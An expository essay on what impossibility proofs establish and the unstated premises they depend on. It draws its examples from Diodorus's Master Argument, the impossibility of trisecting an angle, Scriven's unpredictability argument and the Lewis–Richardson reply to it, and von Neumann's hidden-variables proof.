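# What an impossibility proof establishes, and the hidden premises it rests on

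## What a contradiction rules out

An impossibility proof is an argument that a thing cannot exist, or that nobody can bring it about. The oldest is probably the Greek proof that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square (Lützen 2011, *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*). Physicists call their own impossibility results no-go theorems. The entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, a wiki for mathematics and physics, defines one as a theorem showing that an approach is impossible even though it seems possible. Economists have proved that no voting rule meets every condition on certain short lists of reasonable conditions. More recently, researchers have offered proofs about artificial intelligence, for instance that nobody could be sure of containing a superintelligent program.

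To prove that a square's side and diagonal have no common unit, suppose that some unit fits exactly m times into the side and n times into the diagonal. Take the largest such unit, so that m and n have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem, n² = 2m², so n is even. Write n = 2k. Then m² = 2k², so m is also even, which contradicts m and n having no common factor. This form of argument, in which the prover assumes a claim, derives a contradiction and rejects the claim, is called a *reductio ad absurdum*, or reductio.

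The contradiction depended on both the assumption of a common unit and Pythagoras's theorem. Nearly every reductio has these two parts. The target possibility, P, is what the prover wants to show is impossible. An auxiliary premise, H, is anything else the prover needs to reach the contradiction. A hidden premise is an auxiliary premise that the prover uses without stating it, or that popular summaries of the proof leave out.

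If P and H together yield a contradiction, they are not both true. Concluding not-P requires also asserting H. Someone who asserts P instead can conclude not-H by the same reasoning.

Suppose a detective wants to show that the butler did not kill his employer in London. The detective assumes that he did. Witnesses put the butler in Leeds from morning to midnight, and the killer was in the house when the victim died that evening, so the butler both was and was not in the house. This contradiction shows only that the claims cannot all be true. A colleague who trusts the butler's fingerprints on the decanter more than she trusts the witnesses can use the same derivation to conclude that the witnesses lied. People rarely state a premise as obvious as the killer being in the house, but it is false if the victim drank poison that the butler had put in the decanter the night before.

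Logicians call a collection like this a minimal inconsistent set. Its members cannot all be true, but removing any one of them leaves a consistent set. Deciding which member to give up, and how much to doubt each one, depends on evidence and probability, because logic alone does not rank them.

### Possible separately, impossible together

The detective only wanted to show that the butler did not do it. An impossibility proof is meant to show something stronger, that P could not have been true, so it matters much more whether H is necessarily true or only happens to be true.

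If pure logic leads from P and H to a contradiction, then necessarily P and H are not both true. In modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, this is written □¬(P ∧ H), where □ means "necessarily". It is equivalent to □(H → ¬P), which means that necessarily, if H holds then P does not. If H is itself necessary, then not-P is necessary too, so P is impossible. If H is true but might have been false, then P is false but may still be possible. If H is merely possible, it follows that P is not necessary, but not whether P is true or whether it is possible.

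A model with two possible worlds shows this. A possible world is a complete way things could be. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one world and necessary if it is true in all of them. Let P be "White wins this game of chess" and H be "Black wins this game of chess".

| | P | H | P and H |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | true | false | false |
| World 2 | false | true | false |

No world contains both victories, so necessarily not-(P and H). But P holds in World 1 and H holds in World 2, so each is possible even though they are not jointly possible, that is, able to hold together. Someone who proves that White's winning contradicts Black's winning, and then adds that Black can certainly win, has shown nothing about White's chances. David Lewis and Jane Richardson made this point in their reply to Michael Scriven's proof that human choice is unpredictable.

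Aristotle's own test for possibility runs into the same trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus*, Aristotle proposed in the *Metaphysics* that we suppose the thing is actual and see whether anything impossible results. The entry applies this test to a person sitting in a room where nobody is standing. If we suppose that he stands, then somebody is standing in a room where nobody is standing. This is a contradiction, so by the test he cannot stand up. The mistake is to hold fixed a premise ("nobody in this room is standing") that is true but not necessary. The entry suggests holding only some propositions fixed, such as the necessary truths. If nothing is held fixed, only self-contradictory statements come out impossible.

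Necessity also comes in degrees, and P is impossible only to the degree that H is necessary. If H is a theorem of arithmetic, P is impossible without qualification. If H is a law of physics, P is physically impossible, though it might be possible under other laws. If H describes how engineers happen to build computers this decade, P is impossible only while they keep building them that way. When a proof has several auxiliary premises, the least necessary one determines the degree to which P is impossible.

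### Aristotle on blaming the wrong premise

A reductio can also fail, whether or not H is true, because the contradiction doesn't depend on P. Aristotle calls this "false cause" in *Prior Analytics* and gives a test for it, which is to remove the hypothesis and see whether the same impossibility still follows from the remaining premises. If it does, the hypothesis wasn't needed to derive it.

In Aristotle's crude example, a man wants to prove that the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit. He assumes that they do, then rehearses Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. The absurdity he reaches has no connection with squares. In a subtler case, the hypothesis shares a term with the rest of the argument. The hypothesis is that A belongs to B (as "animal" belongs to "horse"), the other premises are that B belongs to C and C to D, and it is false that B belongs to D. That false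 result follows from the other two premises even without the hypothesis. Aristotle also warns against misusing the test to defend a hypothesis on the ground that a different one would have led to the same absurdity, since one false result can follow from several assumptions. For example, it follows that parallels meet both if the interior angle is greater than the exterior and if a triangle contains more than two right angles.

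In *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle describes an argument that soul and life are not the same. The arguer assumes that coming-to-be is the contrary of perishing, and that death is a kind of perishing and the contrary of life. So life is a kind of coming-to-be, and to live is to come to be. That is impossible, so the arguer concludes that soul and life are different. But the impossibility follows from the premises about life and death alone, without the assumption that soul and life are the same.

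The argument is valid in modern classical logic, because anything follows from premises that contradict one another. But this also makes it worthless, since the same premises would equally well "prove" that soul and life are the same. Aristotle's notion of deduction is narrower. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* quotes, the conclusion has to result from the premises "because of their being so".

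Aristotle remarks that in arguments of this type "we are bound to demolish one of the premisses", but his test of removing premises in turn cannot settle which. If the contradiction survives the removal of P, the prover has shown nothing against P. If the contradiction disappears, P was needed to produce it, but so was every other premise in a minimal inconsistent set. The butler's guilt and his alibi both pass the test, for example.

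### The Master Argument

How far apart competent people can end up after accepting the same contradiction is clear from an argument that was famous in antiquity. Its inventor, Diodorus Cronus, taught in Athens and Alexandria and died around 284 BCE. His own text has not survived. The main witness is the Stoic teacher Epictetus, in *The Discourses of Epictetus* (translation of 1916), who reports three propositions, any two of which conflict with the third:

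- Everything true about the past is necessary.
- The impossible does not follow from the possible.
- Something is possible that neither is true nor ever will be.

Diodorus was so persuaded that past truths are necessary, and that the impossible never follows from the possible, that he gave up unrealised possibilities. He concluded that nothing is possible unless it is or will be true. On this view, a person who is not a lawyer and never becomes one could not have been one. Many in antiquity thought this threatened human freedom, and the Stoics looked for another way to resolve the contradiction. In Book 2, Chapter 19 of the *Discourses*, Epictetus reports that Cleanthes and his school kept unrealised possibilities and denied that all past truths are necessary. Chrysippus and his school accepted that past truths are necessary but held that the impossible can sometimes follow from the possible.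 Epictetus imagines being asked which view he holds and answers that he does not know.

Chrysippus gave up the rule that takes any reductio from "something impossible follows from P" to "P is impossible". This was a large concession, because most impossibility proofs need that rule for their last step. The rule is safe enough if one applies it to all the premises used to derive the impossibility. If an impossibility follows from P and H together, then their combination is impossible, but P may still be possible.

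The three propositions do not contradict one another as they stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialectical School* (2004), following the twentieth-century logician Arthur Prior, reconstructs the derivation using two premises that Epictetus does not mention. One is that if something is the case now, then it has always been the case that it would be. The other is that if something neither is nor will be true, then at some past time it was already the case that it never would be. The reconstruction runs as follows, using a man called Dio as an example.

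1. Suppose that "Dio is in Corinth" neither is nor ever will be true.
2. Then at some past time it was already the case that Dio would never be in Corinth.
3. That is a truth about the past, so it is necessary.
4. Its denial, "it has always been the case that Dio would be in Corinth at some time", is therefore impossible.
5. But if Dio is in Corinth, then it has always been the case that he would be. So the impossible statement in step 4 follows from "Dio is in Corinth".
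6. The impossible does not follow from the possible. Hence "Dio is in Corinth" is impossible.

Both unstated premises are open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the one behind step 5 seems to assume determinism, and someone who thinks the future is open has no reason to accept it. The one behind step 2 depends on the structure of time. Suppose that time is continuous and that Dio leaves Corinth for good, with noon the first instant at which he is gone. Every instant before noon is followed by others before noon at which he is still in the city, so it was not true at any time before noon that he would never be there again. Or suppose that time has a first moment, with no past. All three of Epictetus's propositions can be true together at that moment. Such a case is a countermodel, in which the target possibility holds and an auxiliary premise fails, and it shows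 that the proof needs that premise. According to the encyclopedia, scholars generally assume that Diodorus thought of time as a series of separate moments without a beginning. Neither case can arise if time is like that, so the premise about the past is harmless, and he may never have noticed that he was using it.

Step 3 is also doubtful. "Dio has not been to Athens" is true and in the past tense, but a trip next week will make it false. "It was once the case that Dio would never be in Corinth" looks similar, because its truth depends on what Dio does next.

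All this concerns a reconstruction, and some scholars doubt that there is anything to reconstruct. Massie, in *Diodorus Cronus and the Logic of Time*, thinks the unstated reasoning probably never existed as an argument, and a Florida State University dissertation, *The Master Argument of Diodorus Cronus* (1992), finds the surviving accounts too sketchy to tell whether the argument was valid. So nobody can say which hidden premises Diodorus relied on. But the ancient logicians whose replies survive argued over the three listed propositions, and none is recorded as questioning an unlisted one.

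### Trisecting an angle

Every reductio has auxiliary premises, and a stubborn enough believer in P can always reject one of them instead of P. This may seem to imply that nobody ever proves anything impossible. The trisection of an angle is a good test of this objection, because its impossibility is as firm as any known.

The problem is to divide a given angle into three equal parts with straightedge and compass. Under the rules Lützen sets out, one may only draw the straight line through two given points and the circle with a given centre and radius. The points where these cross count as newly given. The result must be exact and reached in a finite number of steps.

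On coordinate axes, lines have linear equations and circles have quadratic ones, so finding where they cross takes at most ordinary arithmetic and a square root. Starting from a unit length, a straightedge and compass can therefore produce only lengths that can be reached from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. The French mathematician Pierre Wantzel concluded in 1837 that if such a length is a root of an irreducible polynomial (one with rational coefficients that does not factor into lower-degree polynomials with rational coefficients), then the degree of that polynomial is a power of 2. This is the unit-length case of his main theorem, as given in Lützen (2009), *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*

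An angle of 60° is easy to construct, since it is the corner of an equilateral triangle. To trisect it is to construct 20°, and with it a segment of length x = cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, with θ = 20° and cos 60° = 1/2, gives

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

If this cubic factored, one factor would have degree 1 and the equation would have a rational root. Substituting y = 2x turns the equation into y³ − 3y − 1 = 0, whose only possible rational roots are 1 and −1. The left side equals −3 at y = 1 and 1 at y = −1, so there is no rational root and the cubic is irreducible. Its degree is 3, which is not a power of 2, so straightedge and compass cannot produce x.

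A believer in trisection could keep P only by rejecting an auxiliary premise. Those premises are facts about coordinates, arithmetic and cosines, and they hold wherever Euclidean geometry holds, which is the only place where the problem arises. The restriction on tools is part of P, the possibility that somebody trisects 60° with these tools under these rules, and is not an auxiliary premise. H is necessary, so P is unconditionally impossible.

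Wantzel also relied on hidden premises. Lützen had to add two lemmas that Wantzel used without stating, one of them the trivial remark that if arithmetic on earlier roots yields one solution of a quadratic equation, it also yields the other. The proof also contained a minor mistake, which, as far as Lützen knows, nobody noticed until Robin Hartshorne pointed it out in 2000. Lützen credits the first completely rigorous proof to the Danish mathematician Julius Petersen, in the 1870s. The theorem still holds, and leaving the lemmas unstated did it no harm because they can be proved.

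If the ruler has two marks on it, the geometer can trisect 60° by a method that goes back to Archimedes. Let the angle have its corner at B and one side along a horizontal line, and let A be the point on the other side whose distance from B equals the distance between the marks. The geometer draws the circle around B through A and extends the horizontal line backwards beyond B. Keeping the ruler's edge on A, the geometer then slides and turns it until one mark sits on the circle, at C, and the other on the extended line, at D, with C between A and D. The lengths AB, BC and CD are now equal. Call the angle at D b. Triangle BCD has two equal sides, so its angle at B is also b, and its exterior angle at C is 2b. Triangle ABC also has two equal sides, so its angle at A is 2b. The original angle is the exterior angle of triangle ABD at B, so it equals 2b + b = 3b, and the angle at D is exactly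 a third of it.

A geometer who keeps to straightedge and compass but gives up exactness can also get as close as she likes to a third of an angle. Bisecting twice yields a quarter of the angle. Repeating this on each new quarter and adding the results gives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which approaches 1/3. For a 60° angle, the first ten terms come within 0.00002° of the required 20°.

Neither method contradicts Wantzel, because his theorem covers only trisection with a compass and unmarked straightedge. The Math Doctors' *Frequently Questioned Answers* describes what mathematicians have proved impossible as "a specific task using specific methods". The sentence "it is impossible to trisect an angle" is false because it leaves out the methods. Its target possibility is trisection by any means, and the limit on tools becomes a hidden premise instead of part of P. Anyone can make that premise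 false by putting two marks on a ruler. Lützen thinks that amateurs who send trisections to universities have usually missed both this distinction and the fact that mathematicians have a proof, not just a long record of failure. The second mistake was more excusable in 1775, when the Académie des Sciences in Paris stopped reviewing such submissions, because Wantzel's proof was still 62 years away.

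The same rewriting works for any reductio. Anyone who has proved not-(P and H) can include H in the statement of the theorem and conclude, without further conditions, that P-under-H is impossible. The objection that nobody ever proves anything impossible therefore fails. Whether the result applies to a particular case depends on whether H holds there. Few people mind the restriction in the case of trisection, since the tools were the point of the puzzle. But the usual short form, "impossible with ruler and compass", can mislead because, as Lützen observes, the construction with the marks is also in a sense made with a ruler.

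## Scriven's proof that human choice is unpredictable

Every auxiliary premise in the proof about trisecting an angle is a theorem, so nobody can avoid the conclusion by doubting one. Proofs in philosophy seldom have this advantage. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some human choices cannot be predicted, even in principle. His proof needs a premise that he did not state and seems not to have noticed. Suppes (1964) replied to the argument at a philosophy meeting in May 1963, before the 1965 publication.

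Scriven started from self-defeating predictions. For example, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver sees what the agent expects of him, takes more care and has no further accidents. Such cases do little to show that behaviour is unpredictable, because the agent could have kept his opinion to himself, so Scriven wanted a case in which keeping the prediction secret would not help.

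Scriven imagines two people, a predictor and an avoider. The avoider cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between his options. He could let a quantum device choose for him, and with n options the predictor's chance of being right would fall to 1 in n. But this makes him only as unpredictable as the device. His better plan is to find out what she knows about him, work out what she will predict, and do something else. This works even if she locks her prediction in a safe.

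The proof has three conditions. The avoider chooses rationally among two or more options, any of which he is able to take. He wants to falsify whatever the predictor predicts. And he knows what information she has, and can calculate anything it implies about his choice before he has to choose. The reductio is short:

1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the avoider will choose A, and that he will in fact choose A.
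2. The predictor is rational, so she predicts A.
3. The avoider has her information, so he knows that she predicts A.
4. He wants to falsify her prediction, so he chooses something else.
5. This contradicts step 1. So her information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection to step 4 that a person about whom we knew everything could not do otherwise. A predictor guesses whether the avoider will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and the avoider turns the other way. There is one chance in two that the guess matched what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds in which the avoider defies every guess, the chance that none of them matched is less than one in a thousand. This is good evidence that he can defy a prediction he has heard. For predictions he has not heard, Scriven relied on the third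 condition, which lets the avoider work them out.

Scriven concluded that his argument also applies to a computer programmed to do the opposite of what is predicted, and that psychologists will never know enough to predict everything other psychologists do. He also concluded that determinism is false if it means that anyone with enough information could infer what will happen. He thought that events could still be explained exactly after they happened.

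### The compatibility premise

The predictor can't escape Scriven's proof by making a prediction and then reversing it, though this is many people's first suggestion. As Lewis and Richardson explain in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), however often she reverses herself, the avoider duplicates her final prediction and violates it. Their own objection to the proof concerns what it takes for her failure to matter.

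A choice is unpredictable in principle only if it defeats an ideal predictor, one who knows all the data and laws, makes no errors in calculation, and can calculate enough to finish. If a predictor fails because she ran out of time, her failure doesn't show that the choice was unpredictable in this sense. Scriven never lists these conditions for the predictor, but he relies on them in step 2, where he assumes that a rational predictor will have worked out whatever her information implies. The avoider has to meet the same conditions, and Scriven does state them in that case. He is entitled to assume them because he is trying to prove only that some possible situation defeats prediction.

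Even if both people know everything relevant and calculate without error, they may not both be able to calculate enough, because each is working out what the other will do. The amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. So the proof requires a pair of amounts at which each person has enough to finish, given what the other has. Lewis and Richardson call this the compatibility premise. They find "no reason whatsoever" to accept it, and they think that its leading to Scriven's conclusion is a convincing reason to reject it. In the terms used earlier, they accept that P and H conflict, keep P (the choice is predictable in principle), and read the proof as a reductio of H.

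There is a good argument against the premise that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. Suppose that the world is deterministic and that the predictor's information is true and complete. If she finishes without error, her prediction is correct. If the avoider also finishes, he does something other than what she predicted, so her prediction is incorrect. The prediction cannot be both, so in a deterministic world a perfect predictor and her avoider never both finish. Scriven could keep the premise by giving up determinism, but his result was interesting because it did not depend on any indeterminism in physics.

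### Two pairs of budgets

Suppose the avoider can take a steps of calculation and the predictor can take p. Suppose also that each has to follow everything the other does and then take one more step to write down the result. The predictor then needs a + 1 steps and the avoider needs p + 1.

For both to finish, p must be at least a + 1 and a must be at least p + 1. Together these require p to be at least p + 2, which is impossible. So they can't both finish, however large their budgets are.

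| Avoider has | Predictor has | Who finishes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 101 steps | the predictor | her prediction is correct |
| 102 steps | 101 steps | the avoider | she has no valid prediction and can only guess |
| 100 steps | 100 steps | neither | one guess against another |

Suppose instead that each has found a short cut, so that the predictor needs 10 + a/2 steps and the avoider needs 10 + p/2. If both have 20 steps, each needs 10 + 20/2 = 20, so both finish, and the compatibility premise is true for these numbers. The avoider still defeats the predictor, and a lack of computing power can't explain the predictor's failure, because she had all the steps she needed.

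The compatibility premise is necessary for Scriven's conclusion, but on these numbers it is not sufficient. If the predictor uses 40 steps, the avoider needs 30, so an avoider with only 20 loses. For one avoider to defeat every predictor, the number of steps he needs would have to stay below some fixed limit, however much the predictor calculates.

The first pair of requirements seems closer to the truth. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that, by the time hierarchy theorem in complexity theory, predicting an agent might take as much computing as the agent uses to choose, though a man who orders the same lunch every day takes little computing to predict. But when an avoider is retracing the predictor's calculation, neither has much room for short cuts. If each needs even slightly more computing than the other has, they cannot both finish.

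Lewis and Richardson compare the situation to an arms race, citing Lewis F. Richardson's work on how many arms each country thinks it needs given what its rival has. The compatibility premise corresponds to the assumption that some pair of armament levels would satisfy both countries. No such pair exists if each country insists on having one more missile than the other.

### "Both can do enough"

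Lewis and Richardson blame an ambiguity in ordinary language for leading a careful philosopher to overlook this premise. The predictor can in principle do enough calculation to finish against any given avoider, and the avoider can in principle do enough to finish against any given predictor. Both claims are true in the first example, where each side needs only one more step than the other. People might naturally summarize them as "both can do enough", but that can also mean that both can do enough against each other. This second reading is the compatibility premise, and it is false in the same example.

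The ambiguity is in the order of the quantifiers, the words "every" and "some". Compare these two claims:

- For every predictor, there is some avoider whom she cannot predict.
- There is some avoider whom no predictor can predict.

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Suppose that predicting an avoider with a steps takes a + 1 steps, and defeating a predictor with p steps takes p + 1. An avoider with p + 1 steps then defeats a predictor with p steps, but a predictor with p + 2 steps can predict that avoider. Lewis and Richardson accept the argument in a note as far as the first claim. They think Scriven plainly wanted the second and could not reach it without the compatibility premise.

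Scriven came close to this point. He considered the objection that a choice is unpredictable only if nobody can predict it, not even someone who knows things the avoider doesn't. He replied by comparing his result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem, he said, shows that systems of certain important types always leave some formula unprovable, however much we strengthen them. It does not show that one formula is unprovable in every system. In the same way, he thought, each increase in knowledge would make new predictions possible but leave others impossible. The comparison is fair, but it supports only the weaker claim that for every predictor there is some avoider she cannot predict.

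Later work on the limits of inference has the same structure. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that for any device that answers questions about the universe, there is something it cannot infer. The proof uses a question about the device's own answer. If the device has to answer yes or no to "Will your answer be no?", it will be wrong either way. The result holds even if the universe has finitely many states and the device can compute more than any ordinary computer. But according to the paper, a second device may be able to infer what the first could not.

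A related paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, concludes that even a classical, finite universe without chaos cannot contain two scientists who are both infallible in their calculations about it. This result depends on its own auxiliary premise, that any question put to one computer could occur together with any question put to its copy.

### An avoider without limits

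Scriven could try to do without the compatibility premise by letting the avoider calculate for as long as he likes. The avoider then puts off his choice until he has either duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor cannot finish. Whatever finite number of steps the predictor can take, he can take more, so better equipment would not help her, and her failure looks like a failure in principle.

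Lewis and Richardson agree that such an avoider would be unpredictable, but deny that he is possible. If the avoider can be unlimited, they argue, so can the predictor. If both are unlimited and neither stops before finishing, then once one of them finishes, the other has only a finite calculation left to follow and eventually finishes too. In that case the compatibility premise is true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops. So an unlimited avoider would have to be capable of endless calculation, and they do not accept that anyone could be, even in principle.

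Their reply depends on another distinction in quantifier order. They grant that, for any amount of calculation, there could be an avoider able to do that much, but they do not grant that a single avoider could do every amount.

Allowing endless calculation does not help Scriven much, though someone used to the theory of computation may find a limit too strict, since that theory routinely puts none on time or memory. Two unlimited opponents would wait for each other forever, so the avoider would never make a choice for the predictor to miss. Endless calculation also conflicts with Scriven's third condition, which has the avoider finish calculating before he must choose. He could meet that deadline only if his speed were unlimited.

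### Predictors inside the world they predict

More recent writers have mostly discussed a simpler machine, called a counterpredictive device. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. The box is easy to build and fully deterministic. The paradox of predictability is the puzzle of what happens when the box is fed a prediction by the intelligence that Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and can therefore calculate the whole future.

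The device waits for the prediction instead of duplicating anyone's calculation, so, as Ismael notes, it doesn't matter who calculates faster. However much time and computing power the predictor has, her answer will be wrong if she has to give it to the device before the device acts. Here one avoider does defeat every predictor, and the argument does not need the compatibility premise.

But it proves less, because it rules out only a correct prediction that reaches the device in time. A predictor can again succeed by keeping her prediction secret. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes one who seals her prediction in an envelope, to be opened only after the event. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that a predictor who has to give an answer may even know the right one. If she knows that she is going to announce "red", she also knows that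 the device will flash green, but she cannot say so without making it false. Scriven had set aside such cases at the start, on the ground that a secret prediction is still a prediction.

An observer outside the universe would have no trouble either. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst credits Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers with stressing, in 2010, that the paradox arises only because the prediction is a physical event that the device can react to. Rummens has since suggested dropping the idea of an external predictor, because nobody has defined what powers it would have. He also rejects Victor Gijsbers's claim that every version of the paradox comes from undecidability, the fact that no single algorithm answers certain questions about programs correctly in all cases. He argues that in some versions everyone can work out what will happen.

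Ismael argues that the predictor inside the universe could never have the information she would need to succeed. In Newton's physics, the forces the predictor knows about determine what happens next only if there are no others, and no amount of observation can establish that. In special relativity, influences travelling at the speed of light can reach the device by the time it acts even though they had not reached the predictor when she made her prediction. If determinism is true, the total state of the world fixes the future, but it does not follow that anyone in the world can know that state.

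Dorst objects, first, that in other possible universes an inhabitant could learn the total state. In a world like John Conway's *Game of Life*, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, an inhabitant might survey every cell out to a clearly marked edge. Dorst's second objection is that the predictor doesn't need to know the total state, because a lucky guess would be enough. Dorst imagines a scholar, Avi, who has guessed the laws and some past state of the universe. An envious colleague, Trey, plans to calculate what her guess implies a counterpredictive device will do, then feed the result into the device. If Trey calculates correctly and the device works, Avi's guess must be wrong, even though the state she guessed is long past. Dorst thinks her confidence should collapse when she hears of the plan, but that depends on how much she trusts Trey. If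 she has better evidence for her guess than for his competence, she should expect him to make a mistake or lose interest.

Dorst defends a solution that Ismael proposed in her 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free* and has since given up. On this view, the laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens, including Avi's guess and what Trey's device does with it. So if a guess leads to a false prediction, it was never a correct summary. The solution works only if future facts don't exist yet, and Dorst admits that this view of time seems to conflict with some of our best physics. Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin, whom Dorst cites, think the combination is logically impossible and that nothing else needs explaining. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and argues that the paradox is irrelevant to whether deterministic systems are predictable.

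Neither Ismael nor Dorst defends the compatibility premise or mentions anyone who has, but a similar premise comes up in their debate. Ismael says that if perfect predictors inside the universe are physically possible, then the laws must also allow a world in which one is connected to a counterpredictive device. Without this step, the contradiction rules out only a predictor connected in this way to a working device, and a world with the predictor and no device remains possible. Dorst first follows other writers in reasoning that the predictor must be impossible, since the devices are obviously possible. He then allows that this may be too crude, and that the predictor may be impossible only where there is a working device in her future.

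## Hidden premises in two physics theorems

Scriven's missing premise was about how much two people could calculate. A premise can also enter a proof earlier, when its author chooses the mathematics for stating the problem. A representation premise is the assumption that the chosen mathematical structure covers every way the thing being ruled out could come about. The trisection proof's translation of constructions into arithmetic is a harmless example, because the rules of the puzzle fix what counts as a construction. Physics has no such rules given in advance, so its representation premises usually rest on evidence, and new ideas can overturn them.

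### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. Two electrons prepared in exactly the same way can give different results in the same measurement. Perhaps the electrons differed all along in some respect that the theory leaves out. Physicists call such missing facts hidden variables. The idea had already worked for gases, whose behaviour physicists explained by averaging over the positions and velocities of molecules that nobody could track. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann examined whether it could also work for quantum mechanics, and many physicists came to believe he had proved that it could not.

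His argument is a reductio. If hidden variables exist, then in principle someone could sort electrons in the same quantum state into finer groups, and within each group every measurement would have one definite result. Von Neumann called such groups dispersion-free, because their results have no spread. He derived a contradiction from four premises, which Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out in detail. In simplified form they are:

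- Every physical quantity has an average value in every group of systems.
- The average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure those quantities together.
- Each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator, and any function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
- The operator for a sum of quantities is the sum of their operators.

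In simple cases, an operator is a square table of numbers. The possible results of measuring the quantity an operator represents are its eigenvalues, which can be calculated from the table. The operators act on a Hilbert space, the vector space in which quantum mechanics represents states.

Von Neumann showed from these premises that the average of any quantity in any group equals Tr(UR), where R is the operator for the quantity, U is a single operator that describes the group, and Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024) give the next step in *Hidden Variables*. In a dispersion-free group, the average of a quantity's square equals the square of its average. Take the quantity that is 1 if a test finds the system in state φ and 0 if it does not. This quantity is its own square, so its average must also be its own square, which makes the average 0 or 1 whichever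 state φ is. But one state can change continuously into another, and the average changes continuously with it, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1. The average is therefore 0 for every state or 1 for every state. In the first case, no test would ever find the system in any state, and in the second, tests would be certain to find it in each of several mutually exclusive states.

### Averages that add up and values that do not

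The second premise, additivity, is true of every group that physicists can prepare, but it fails for the finer groups that the proof is about, as the spin of an electron shows. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let x and y be two directions at right angles. The sum of the operators for spin along x and y is √2 times the operator for spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring the sum gives +√2 or −√2. This measurement needs a magnet in a third orientation. Physicists can't make it by adding an x result to a y result, because no experiment measures both on one electron at the same time.

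In a dispersion-free group, the average of a quantity is its value. Bub (2010) explains in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* that additivity would then require two numbers, each +1 or −1, to add up to +√2 or −√2, but their sum can only be 2, 0 or −2.

If 1,000 electrons all have spins pointing along the diagonal, measuring the sum gives √2, or about 1.414, every time. Measuring the spin along x instead gives +1 for about 854 electrons and −1 for about 146, an average of about 0.707. The average along y is also about 0.707, so the two averages add up to 1.414. In a hidden-variable theory, each electron can have a definite value along x, along y and along the diagonal before anyone measures it. The averages then add up across the 1,000 electrons even though the values do not add up for any single electron.

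Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, made this objection in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". Additivity holds for a group of electrons in the same quantum state because it follows from the quantum formula for averages. But nobody had shown that the formula still applies to electrons picked out by a further, undiscovered feature. Hermann called the proof circular because applying the formula to those electrons assumes that no such feature affects the results, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

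Hermann's objection had little effect. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) describes how she sent an earlier version to several leading physicists in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying for Niels Bohr, conceded at once that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics, though he thought there were strong physical reasons against one. Hermann's published essay appeared in a philosophy series that few physicists read, and it argued that there was no need to look for hidden variables.

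John Bell, who did not know of Hermann's work, published the same objection in 1966. He wrote that additivity is a peculiar property of quantum states, and that there is no reason to demand it of each hypothetical hidden state when only their averages have to match what physicists observe. Bell then gave a better proof, which demands additivity only for quantities that an experiment can measure together and still excludes dispersion-free states when the Hilbert space has three or more dimensions. But he also questioned a premise of this proof, that the result of measuring one quantity does not depend on which others the experimenter measures with it.

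By then a countermodel had existed for fourteen years. In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. Its predictions are the same as those of quantum mechanics. Bub describes Bohm's example of a particle shut in a box. According to the theory, the particle is at rest. When someone measures its momentum, the measurement changes the wave and sets the particle moving, and the result is one of two equal and opposite values, each half the time. The result therefore does not reveal a momentum the particle had beforehand.

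Einstein, Wolfgang Pauli and Werner Heisenberg all disliked this feature, which keeps the proof from applying to the theory. Pauli called the theory an "uncashable check" because it had no observable consequences of its own. That may be a good reason not to adopt the theory, but it can still serve as a countermodel, which only has to be consistent and agree with the evidence. According to Bohm, von Neumann himself thought the work was correct and even elegant, though he expected difficulties extending it to spin.

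### What von Neumann claimed

In 1988 Bell told a magazine that von Neumann's proof was "not merely false but foolish". Dieks replies that von Neumann never claimed to have ruled out every kind of hidden variable. Von Neumann wrote in his introduction that hidden variables would hardly be possible in a satisfactory way, because they conflict with certain basic postulates of quantum mechanics. He later added that it would be an exaggeration to declare causality finished, since quantum mechanics might be false. The English translation may have made him sound bolder. Golub and Lamoreaux point to a passage where he wrote of being able to *prüfen* (test) the possibility of hidden variables, which the translator rendered as "prove". They admit that Hermann probably read the German.

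Bub and Dieks also defend the additivity premise. If no experiment can measure two quantities together, it is unclear what their sum is. They think von Neumann defined it as the quantity whose average always equals the sum of the two averages. In that case additivity is true by definition, and hidden variables must violate the fourth premise, which links sums of quantities to sums of operators. Mermin and Schack answer that the fourth premise can serve as the definition instead. Additivity is then a claim about the world, and it is false for hidden states.

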